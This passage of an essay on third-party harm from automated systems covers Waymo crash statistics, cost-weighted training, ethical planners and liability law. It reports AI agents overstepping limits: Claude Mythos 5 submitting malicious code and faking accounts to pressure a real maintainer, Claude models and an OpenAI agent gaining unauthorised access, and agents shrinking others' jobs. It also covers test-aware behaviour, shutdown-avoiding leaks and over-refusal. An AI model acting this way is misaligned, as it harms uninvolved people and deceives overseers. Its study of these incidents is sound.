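Waymo's good record can't be extended to other companies. IIHS found 41 reportable crashes of Cruise cars with no driver aboard, and judged that the Cruise car was or may have been the main contributor in nine of them. For Waymo, it was 10 of 64. But nobody can compare Cruise's crash rate with Waymo's or human drivers' without full mileage for Cruise. Waymo's results also apply only to the places where it drives, which Quartz (2026) describes as pre-mapped urban roads.

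IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the study showed Waymo's cars to be safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the current data system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously. IIHS wants the government to require mileage reports from every operator.

Companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify these descriptions and checked its answers against separate data fields. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model identified it as such from the text in only seven. The model's instructions were to ignore fault and use only the physical contact, but its answers still tended to follow the company's framing.

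The descriptions also didn't mention the injury in 18 of the 241 crashes with a recorded injury, or the airbag deployment in 20 of the 112 crashes with a recorded deployment. IIHS's researchers also relied on descriptions, but they checked the airbag field separately, and human readers may be harder to mislead.

IIHS noted police involvement in 16% of the crashes that it had judged too minor to report. If, as a deliberately harsh test, the same share of Waymo's excluded driverless crashes were added to the count, the total would rise from 64 to about 113. Waymo's crash rate would then be about 44% below the human rate, instead of 68%.

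Judgments about fault depend even more on the company's account. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or an airbag deployment, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. That is plausible given how seldom Waymo's cars strike the vehicle in front. Still, outsiders usually can't check an individual report. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from July 2026, in which another car hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then struck a stationary Waymo car. The published version of the report leaves out the street names.

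### Empty cars

A driverless taxi is often empty, for example on its way to pick someone up. IIHS found that 31 of Waymo's 64 crashed cars were empty, and Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes across all companies involved an empty car. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so its crashes look less severe even if it drives no better.

Jang estimated the size of this effect. In that comparison, 65.6% of crashes by human drivers involved an injury, but only 28.1% of driverless crashes did, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised their injury share to 43.8% and reduced the gap to 21.8 points, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the original gap. The adjustment is rough because trips with passengers may follow different routes or happen at different hours.

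Jang compared how often a crash leads to an injury, whereas Waymo and IIHS compared injury crashes per mile, which also depends on how often cars crash. Jang's result therefore does not mean that 42% of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is an illusion.

Pedestrians and people in other vehicles are just as exposed to an empty car as to a full one, so empty seats can't explain the drop from 93 pedestrian injury crashes to seven. Airbag deployments are another check, because Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard. Crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle were also 82% below the benchmark.

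Empty taxis could still harm third parties by adding traffic. If a taxi drives one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, and the private car it replaces would have driven only the passenger miles, pedestrians are exposed to twice as many miles. At Waymo's current crash rate, they would still have about 85% fewer injury crashes per trip, compared with 93% fewer if the taxi drove no empty miles.

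### Why deaths need so many miles

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven far enough in its cities to get a statistically significant one. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. If a fleet were exactly that dangerous, its chance of getting through a single mile without a death would be $R = 1 - 0.0000000109$, and its chance of getting through $n$ miles would be $R^n$. To claim a lower rate with 95% confidence, the fleet has to drive until that chance falls to 5%:

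$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(R)} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

At the end of June 2026, Waymo was less than 4 million miles short of this mark. Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it passed the mark in early July.

But the calculation requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo doesn't have one. Humanoid Liability, a website about robots and the law, reports that in January 2025 a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car at a red light, and a 27-year-old man died. Waymo's record also includes the death in Dallas in August 2026, reported by CBS News, in which another car had hit the man first.

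Each fatal crash increases the distance needed. The table uses the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, and assumes one death per crash. Its last column uses a different benchmark of 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, based on IIHS's data, in which human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in the four cities.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
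|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

If Waymo kept up its pace, it had driven about 360 million miles by early December. With two fatal crashes, it would fall well short on the national benchmark but pass on the local one. The national benchmark counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. If a crash counts against Waymo even when its car was standing still, the local benchmark is the better match, because it also counts every human driver involved.

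That makes it likely, but not certain, that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. There may be other fatal crashes, and Waymo's mileage total doesn't include Dallas. One or two more deaths could also change the result. Estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% takes about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which would take Waymo more than 40 years at 4 million miles a week. Estimating the pedestrian death rate as precisely would take even more driving, because pedestrians are only a fraction of those killed.

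Small numbers could also explain why a report by researchers at Hunter College and the group Open Plans reached the opposite conclusion. It found that Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Changing Lanes, a newsletter critical of the report, points out that one incident accounts for a third of the statistical evidence. If that means Waymo had three such crashes, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4, given chance variation. Comparing Waymo with professional drivers is still sensible, since its cars would often replace them.

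Waymo has also tested its software on simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but simulations of human crashes can't reveal new kinds of failure, such as a car that drives on with a pedestrian underneath.

### Whether lower totals justify deployment

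The case for deployment is that waiting also hurts people. If the benchmark is right, human drivers covering Waymo's miles would have had 87 more injury crashes with pedestrians. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Most of the people spared are third parties too, but they are easy to leave out of the argument because they don't know they were spared.

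Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is unconvinced by the safety evidence and argues that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. Waymo replies that cities can pursue those too, particularly since private investors pay for its cars. That answers the objection about money. The claim that nobody knows whether robotaxis are safer is now too strong for injuries on the city streets where Waymo operates, but it remains reasonable for deaths and for other companies.

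Teoh and colleagues raise the possibility that robotaxis will increase traffic enough to cancel the safety benefit. On Waymo's figures, injury crashes would rise overall only if its service drove more than five miles for each human-driven mile it replaced, and pedestrian injury crashes would rise only if it drove about 13. Ratios that high seem unlikely for trips that people would otherwise have made by car. A robotaxi trip taken instead of a train ride or a walk replaces no human driving, so it adds risk for people on the street.

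A harder objection is that the totals don't show who bears the remaining risk. As with the two drugs that had the same survival rate, we can't tell from the totals whether a human driver would also have hit the people hurt in the seven pedestrian crashes. We also can't tell whether children benefited as much as adults, or one neighbourhood as much as another. But pedestrian injury crashes fell by more than injury crashes overall, which suggests that passengers were not made safer by putting pedestrians as a group at greater risk.

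Lower totals also can't show whether a particular injury was avoidable, because the benchmark is an average human driver, not a better version of the same car. If a simple software change could have prevented two of the seven pedestrian crashes, the reduction would have risen only from 93% to 95%. A training objective that gave too little weight to pedestrians could therefore go unnoticed in an excellent safety record. Illegally passing a stopped school bus affects these figures only if somebody gets hurt.

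Waymo doesn't treat the comparison with human drivers as proof that its cars are safe enough. It runs separate tests before each software release to try to determine whether they are. Teoh and colleagues also warn that a lower crash rate than humans' does not by itself make a fleet "safe". The totals are a good reason to let Waymo keep operating while it corrects a fault, but they don't make the fault acceptable.

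## Experiments that put the harm into the objective

Crash totals can't show whether a training objective gives pedestrians too little weight, but researchers can test this by training the same system with and without a term for the harm and comparing the results. They have run such experiments with medical images, simulated cars and language models. Accounting for the harm often helped, but the results depended heavily on where it was added, and one careful comparison found that the obvious place was the wrong choice.

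### Weighting the errors in training

A missed case of pneumonia can kill, while a false alarm usually just inconveniences the patient. Developers therefore often train a detector on a loss that penalises misses more heavily. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works on a standard set of chest X-rays, assuming that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

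They compared two methods. The first, weighted training, multiplies the log loss on pneumonia images by 99 relative to other images. The second trains on ordinary log loss and brings in the 99 only afterwards, by converting each predicted probability $q$ into

$$\frac{99q}{99q + (1-q)}$$

This formula is for a yes-or-no diagnosis, and the experiments used a version for several classes. If the model rates a scan at 1%, the adjustment raises the rating to 50%. Flagging every scan above 50% after the adjustment is therefore the same as flagging every scan above 1% before it, and 1% is the value of $F/(F+M)$ when $M$ is 99 times $F$.

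Autor and colleagues trained each version five times and judged both methods by the weighted loss, which is the quantity that weighted training is designed to minimise. They repeated the comparison for three other chest conditions and for two sets of everyday photographs, where they put the extra weight on the hardest category. The table gives averages over the five runs. The last column shows a score for the final classifications, in which a correct call in the favoured category counts 99 times as much as any other correct call.

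| Favoured category | Loss with weighted training | Loss with later adjustment | Reduction in loss | Gain in final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0% |
| Infiltration (shadowing in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

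Later adjustment gave a lower loss than weighted training in every row, and in every row except infiltration, its worst run beat weighted training's best. It improved actual decisions much less, and for two of the chest conditions not at all. Weighted training did clearly better than ordinary training with no adjustment, so ignoring the harm of a miss was the worst option.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two effects of a loss function. It determines which answer the model should give based on what it has learned, and how much the model is rewarded for learning more. The weights lead the model to the right answer given what it has learned, but they can reduce the reward for learning more.

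Suppose a model can't yet distinguish two equally common kinds of scan, one with a 20% chance of pneumonia and one with a 50% chance. Under ordinary log loss, learning the difference lowers the average loss on these scans by about 0.051. With 99-to-1 weights, scaled to average 1, it lowers the loss by only 0.003, because the weighted model's best predictions for the two kinds are close, at 96% and 99%.

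A doctor with a 1% threshold would follow up both a 20% scan and a 50% scan, so it isn't obvious why losing the distinction between them matters. The visual features that separate them presumably also help with fainter cases near the threshold, but the experiments didn't test this directly.

Another possible explanation is statistical noise, since pneumonia made up only 0.3% of the training images and weighted training relies heavily on those few. Autor and colleagues reject a related explanation, that unweighted estimates are more precise, because it would imply that ordinary training does better even without the adjustment. That argument doesn't seem decisive, because unadjusted predictions would do badly on the weighted loss however precise they were, as they don't account for the 99 in its weighting.

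Whichever explanation is right, the result supports Elkan's advice to train on the data as they are and account for the harm from each kind of error afterwards. It also makes the experiment that could have tested Uber's old training objective harder to interpret. If engineers retrained the model with a larger penalty for missed pedestrians and it did no better, that wouldn't prove the car's recognition couldn't be improved, because the penalty might have interfered with learning.

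But the method needs a label for the harm. Somebody had marked which X-rays showed pneumonia, so the model could learn the probability of pneumonia and the designers could decide later how much it mattered. The method can't help people whose harm nobody has labeled, such as the residents of Leonia. The study also covers only single classifications, not systems that take a series of actions.

### Car planners that count other people's risk

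A driverless car's planner, the software that chooses its path and speed, has to compare travel time, comfort and danger. Its designers can include the danger to other people directly in its objective. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner built this way, and its code has been published.

At each moment, the planner generates many possible paths and calculates a risk for every road user on each one. The risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate comes from US crash data and depends mainly on how suddenly the collision would change a person's speed. Suppose $A$ and $B$ have masses $m_A$ and $m_B$ and collide at a relative speed $v$, which depends on how fast each was moving and on the angle between their paths. The change for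 $A$ is then

$$\Delta v_A = v \cdot \frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. A planner that counts only the danger to its own passengers would treat this collision as almost harmless.

The planner rules out any path above a maximum acceptable risk, unless every path exceeds it. It then picks the path with the lowest total cost:

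$$J_{\text{total}} = J_{\text{risk}} + J_{\text{comfort}} + J_{\text{mobility}}$$

When no acceptable path exists, comfort and travel time drop out and only risk counts. The risk cost combines four terms:

- the average risk across all road users
- the average difference in risk between pairs of road users
- the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely
- a discount for the risk to people who are themselves responsible for the danger

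Suppose a car can pass a cyclist closely or leave more room by driving near a wall. The risks here are invented.

| | Risk to the car's passenger | Risk to the cyclist | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0055 | 0.009 |
| Near the wall | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.0025 | 0.001 |

When overtaking a cyclist beside a wall, a planner that counts only the risk to its own occupant passes close to the cyclist. If it also counts the risk to the cyclist, it drives near the wall instead, or stays behind the cyclist if both ways of passing are too dangerous.

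Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner, a selfish planner and one that ignored risk through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, then looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Compared with the selfish planner, theirs significantly reduced the risks to pedestrians and cyclists and increased the risk to the car by a smaller amount. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car because a collision hurts them more.

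The planner calculated these risks and was designed to reduce them. Harm in the crashes that occurred in the simulation is a better test, and total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and to the small number of crashes. Either explanation could be true, but the experiment provides good evidence that the planner shifts calculated risk and little evidence that it prevents injuries. The other road users also followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car.

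For the same reason, the experiment left out the discount for responsibility, the most contentious of the four terms. The discount is meant to reward careful behaviour and discourage people from stepping in front of cars that they know will stop. But it would make a pedestrian who crosses illegally, as Elaine Herzberg did, count for less. Under the formula, nobody's weight in the average can fall to zero, and every motor vehicle bears some responsibility because of its mass. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the exact weights to public debate, and admit that software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

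Later planners differ in whose risk they count and whose they reduce first. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a planner that can minimise risk from the perspective of any one road user or of all of them together. Counting everyone gave the lowest overall risk, but slightly more risk for the car itself. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) applies similar concerns to a car that learns by trial and error. It also describes an earlier design that ranks road users and reduces the risk to the highest-ranked first. Under a strict ranking, no reduction in risk for a lower-ranked road user can justify extra risk to a higher-ranked one. This protects pedestrians if they rank first, but it could also make the car accept a large danger to its passengers to avoid a tiny one to a pedestrian.

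None of these designs helps when the software doesn't predict a collision, as in Tempe. Until the last 1.5 seconds, the calculated risk to Herzberg would have been close to zero, and so would any penalty based on it.

### Penalties for side effects

The designer of a planner like this has to specify who might be hurt and how. Around 2018, researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error from a reward, began looking for a general penalty for disturbing the world, so that designers wouldn't have to list everything worth protecting.

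One of the best-known methods is attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). It gives the agent a second goal, which can be chosen at random, and penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue it. In a simplified form, the new reward is

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\lvert Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varnothing)\rvert$$

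Here $R(s,a)$ is the original reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. $Q(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do at the second goal after that action, $Q(s,\varnothing)$ is how well it could do after waiting instead, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a robot would earn one extra point by taking a shortcut through a shelf of vases, but breaking them would lower $Q$ from 8 to 5. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the penalty is 1.5 points, so the robot goes around, even though $R$ includes no penalty for breaking vases.

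Wainwright and Eckersley built a harder test, SafeLife (2019), from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns, while other patterns on the grid don't affect its reward. Agents trained only to earn points scored well but did a lot of damage to the other patterns. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli added a penalty for changing the agent's ability to achieve a single randomly generated goal. Their agents completed the tasks and avoided many of the side effects, with a modest drop in performance.

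This result is striking because the goal was random and unrelated to the patterns it protected. But the penalty protects the agent's own options, which can differ from other people's. If a delivery robot parks across a wheelchair ramp that it never uses, its abilities hardly change and the penalty is close to zero. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by rewarding an agent for what others can still do after it acts. This comes much closer to accounting for third parties, though the designer again has to specify who the others are and what they are likely to want.

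These experiments took place in small artificial worlds, where "doing nothing" has a clear meaning and the agent has few ways to affect anyone. Neither is true of a language-model agent with a web browser. Published methods for training such agents instead rely mainly on human feedback, written principles and limits on what the agent can access.

### An agent that attacked an outsider

A language-model agent is a program, such as Claude or GPT, that can take actions like running code or sending messages. Its training rewards come largely from people who rate its answers and from automatic checks of whether it completed a task. A stranger who receives one of its messages usually provides no rating or check.

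In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left the models connected to the internet and, according to its *Incident Report*, had disabled some safety filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

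In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its volunteer maintainer to accept it. The maintainer had no connection with the test. The project didn't accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

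AISI then replayed the situation in a simulation to find out why the model had done this. AISI (2026) reported in October that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. This is evidence against the explanation that the model attacked because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the replay, found that the model often wrote in its reasoning that the people were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would hurt real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often.

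This failure differs from the one in Tempe, where the software had the wrong information about a pedestrian. Mythos 5 could state the harm correctly and attacked anyway, so correct information was not enough to prevent the attack. This behavior would be expected if training had rewarded finishing the task much more strongly than sparing outsiders, but it doesn't prove that explanation, because nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the rewards.

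The targets in the replay were simulated, so a model that disbelieved the warning was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right here, since the model had behaved the same way towards a real person in July.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replay, but also remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The answer matters for outsiders because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could still harm them in real use.

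Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. When Anthropic replayed one of these incidents, its newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully less often than older ones, though the same doubt about test awareness applies.

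Anthropic's first search missed the fourth case. After finding it, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Four in 481 million isn't a rate of harm, because most of those transcripts came from settings where the model had no way to reach an outsider.

### Written principles

Companies also tell their models in writing to consider other people. In its first Model Spec, a 2024 document on how its models should behave, OpenAI asked them to weigh benefits and harms to a broad range of people, including the general public. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 is more detailed and lists things to consider before helping with a request, such as how severe and reversible a harm would be, how many people it would affect, and whether those people had consented to the risk.

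Such a document resembles the extra term Varshney wanted in the loss function, because both make the result depend on who gets hurt and how badly. But the document has no effect until a company trains a model on it or puts it in the model's instructions. Anthropic published its constitution six months before Mythos 5 targeted the maintainer.

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, compared these two ways of using it. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations in which an AI follows Claude's constitution. They used these texts to train a small add-on for each of several small open models. As a control, they trained a second add-on on similar texts based on a handbook about careful work, with nothing in it about values. Subtracting the second add-on from the first removed whatever the two had in common.

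The trained add-ons greatly improved the models' scores on automated tests for misbehaviour, but putting a summary of the constitution in the instructions had no significant effect. In another test, an agent with simulated email could leak embarrassing information about someone to reach its goal or avoid a shutdown. The add-ons nearly eliminated these leaks. Written instructions also reduced them, and the constitution worked better than a generic safety prompt, but neither worked as well as training. The add-ons also raised the models' refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points.

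The experiment used the standard loss function for language models, which measures only how well a model predicts the next word and has no term for harm. The models' concern for other people came entirely from the training texts. A loss function that leaves out a harm can therefore still produce a model that avoids it, if the training data show the right behaviour. These results from small models don't show how well this works for the largest models, or when a task reward favours the harmful behaviour.

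### Agents that each serve one user

An agent that serves its user well can still hurt third parties, including other agents' users who depend on the same resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured this effect in 77 scenarios with up to five models, comparing a team of agents that each served one person with a single coordinator that served everyone.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Paliskara and colleagues scored each result by the value of the finished work, as a percentage of the best possible value. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other reached 30%, while a single Opus 5 coordinator reached 64%. For the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

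Some agents also harmed other users directly. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so about once in every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores, so an objective that counted only the group's total would have encouraged it. (Another language model judged whether the owners had consented, and nobody checked its judgments against human ones.)

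Inaction was a bigger problem than selfishness. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own, and telling it to maximise the value of everyone's work, improved the results at every team size. With 4 or 8 users, teams whose lead was also told to rank jobs by value did better than the coordinator. Telling the lead to maximise the value of everyone's work is close to putting the missing people into the objective, although it was done through instructions, without retraining.

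In a second setting, agents acting for urgent patients tried to get appointments at a fully booked clinic. Each booking meant moving a patient with a routine appointment, who then needed a new one. A case counted as a success only if both patients ended up with appointments and the urgent patient's was before a deadline. The Claude agents often failed because they were too hesitant. When Opus 5's agents missed a deadline, they had usually booked a later day instead of moving a routine patient.

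Paliskara and colleagues then instructed the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives, and finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5, compared with 84.3% for its coordinator. Success also required a new appointment for the routine patient, so the urgent patients' gains didn't come at that patient's expense.

In the third setting, changing the agents' values would not have prevented the harm. Groups shared a food order or a booking, and one member made a special request, in some cases for a safety reason such as a medication schedule. In at least 94% of completed team runs, someone sent the request to the agent placing the order. But that agent had read the request before placing the order in only 47% to 67% of completed team runs, because it often checked out before reading its messages.

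Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases, this time blocking checkout until the agent had read everything. Opus 5's teams honoured the request in 73% of these cases, compared with 46% in a rerun without the block. Sonnet 5's teams did so in 62%, compared with 30%. Written house rules against overriding others helped, but the teams still did much worse than the coordinator.

All these people were users of some agent, or at least appeared in the clinic's records. A team lead or a checkout block can't protect someone the system has no record of.

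### How outsiders can object

An outsider who can't influence an agent's objective might still be able to stop the agent, get the damage repaired or complain to whoever runs it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, searched 63 public documents about agents for provisions that would allow this. In their example, a booking agent cancels another passenger's trip. The operator may have a complete record, while the passenger gets no notice and has no way to correct what happened.

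| Feature | Documents that clearly describe it, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the agent uses its tools | 40 |
| Records of what it did | 37 |
| Points where someone can stop it | 6 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 |
| A way to repair a wrong action | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 |

The numbers don't measure how many products offer a remedy, because 46 of the documents are research papers, which have little reason to describe a complaints procedure, and companies may have controls they don't publish. Still, few of the documents mention what happens after a mistake, which is notable because Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose ones with a lot of technical detail.

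An outsider who wants to complain also has to know whose agent caused the harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the victim sees what an agent does, while the company hosting the model has the records that link the agent to an account, and neither can easily match the two. In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack but couldn't tell from the traffic who was behind it. The link to OpenAI emerged only when the two companies' investigations came together.

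To trace an agent to its owner's account, Chocron and colleagues propose planting a distinctive phrase, such as an unusual reference code, where the agent will read it. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, then asks the model's host to search its logs for that phrase within a narrow time window. This found the right account almost every time when the owner wasn't trying to hide. Some owners may rewrite incoming text to remove such phrases, so for them the researchers use details that the agent needs for its task, and removing those makes the agent less useful. The method works only if the host agrees to search, and it can't trace an agent whose owner runs the language model on their own computers, because no outside host has any logs.

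## Whether liability and regulation make deployers count the harm

Once victims know whose system hurt them, they can try to make that company or agency pay. Economists expect such payments to prevent later injuries as well as compensate for past ones, because they give deployers a financial reason to avoid causing injuries. The deterrent works only if victims win often enough and the money comes from someone who can change the system.

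### A $10 million fix

Suppose a robotaxi company expects its cars to injure 25 pedestrians over the next few years, and each injury does $2 million of harm. A $10 million change to the software would prevent 20 of those injuries. The change is worth making because it would reduce the total cost from $50 million to $20 million, including the cost of the change and the five remaining injuries. But the company's own costs depend on how many victims it has to pay.

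| | Company's cost without the fix | Company's cost with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Every victim wins full compensation | $50 million | $20 million |
| One victim in five can sue and win | $10 million | $12 million |

With full liability, the company saves $30 million by fixing the software. If only one victim in five can sue and win, the company saves $2 million by not fixing it, but twenty more people get hurt, and on average 16 of them receive nothing. The fix pays for itself only if at least a quarter of victims win.

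Courts can make up for the lawsuits that victims never bring by awarding successful plaintiffs more than the harm they suffered. If one victim in five wins and receives five times the harm, the company pays as much as if it had compensated all five. This is the main economic argument for punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation.

Liability can also change a decision threshold. In the earlier example, the welfare agency's threshold was 5% when it ignored the harm to people it wrongly accused, and 68% when it counted that harm in full. If one wrongly accused claimant in five won compensation of 2,000, the agency would expect to pay 400 per false flag on average, and its threshold would be about 32%.

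Neither deployer has to change its loss function in response. The car company might instead lower its cars' speed limit or keep them away from schools.

### Negligence, strict liability and companies that can't pay

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a precaution is required when it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. If a fix to a company's cars would cost $10 million and prevent $40 million of harm, the company would be negligent if it skipped the fix. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm its cars cause whether or not it was careful.

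If courts made no mistakes, the company would buy the fix under either negligence or strict liability. It would then pay nothing for the five remaining injuries under negligence, but $10 million under strict liability. Strict liability therefore also gives it a reason to consider whether some routes are worth driving.

The rules also differ in what a victim has to prove. In a negligence case, the victim usually has to identify something the company should have done. That is feasible for a written rule such as Uber's one-second delay, but much harder for a weight in an unpublished training objective. Strict liability avoids some of this difficulty, because the company bears the cost whether or not anyone outside can find the faulty weight. (Most "strict" product liability still requires the victim to prove a defect, so the difference is smaller in practice.)

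Both rules fail if the company can't pay the damages. A company with only $5 million in assets can't lose more than that whatever its cars do, so its investors have no financial reason to put another $10 million into a fix. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, analyses this problem. Compulsory insurance is one remedy. California requires companies to show that they can cover $5 million in damages before they test driverless cars, but that amount may not be enough for even one severe injury.

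Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that regulation works better when companies can't pay for the harm or are likely to escape a lawsuit, and that liability works better when companies understand the risks better than regulators do. All of these conditions can hold for automated systems, which is a reason to use both.

Some companies have asked for regulation themselves. Askell and colleagues describe how Microsoft called for rules on facial recognition in 2018. A company that would prefer to build safeguards against misuse may not recover their cost if it isn't liable for the misuse.

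### What the car companies paid

Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the Tempe crash. The sum is confidential, so other companies can't use it to estimate what a similar death would cost them.

Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to the pedestrian its car had dragged. It also paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, a $500,000 criminal fine and $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission, all for how it reported the crash rather than for the injury. These penalties were tiny compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi service. General Motors cited growing competition and the cost of expanding. Losing its California permits probably hurt Cruise far more than the fines did, because it could no longer carry passengers in its main market.

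The largest award is against Tesla, over the Key Largo crash. According to Expert Institute, the jury set compensation at $59 million for Naibel Benavides's parents and $70 million for Dillon Angulo. It found Tesla 33% at fault, which made Tesla's share $42.57 million. The jury also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. The driver had settled with the victims before the trial (Insurance Journal, 2026).

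Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million.

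The full award is 5.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation. If damages should make up for missing lawsuits, that multiple makes sense when roughly one in six comparable victims can win. The limit the states want would fit one in four. Nobody knows the true proportion, and the jury was punishing Tesla's conduct, not estimating how many victims can win.

In most such cases, the amount paid is never made public. In September 2026 Tesla settled with the family of a man whose Model S hit a fire engine in California with Autopilot on, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). The terms are confidential, and no jury will hear the evidence about how Tesla described Autopilot. The man was a customer, not a third party, but the effect on outsiders is similar.

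### What public agencies paid

| | Compensation | Years from the start of the harm to the agreement or offer |
|---|---|---|
| **Detroit** | $300,000 to Robert Williams | 4 |
| **Michigan** | $20 million to people whose money the state had taken after false fraud findings | 9 |
| **Australia** | A$112 million in a 2020 settlement and a further A$475 million agreed in 2025, besides refunds | 4 and 9 |
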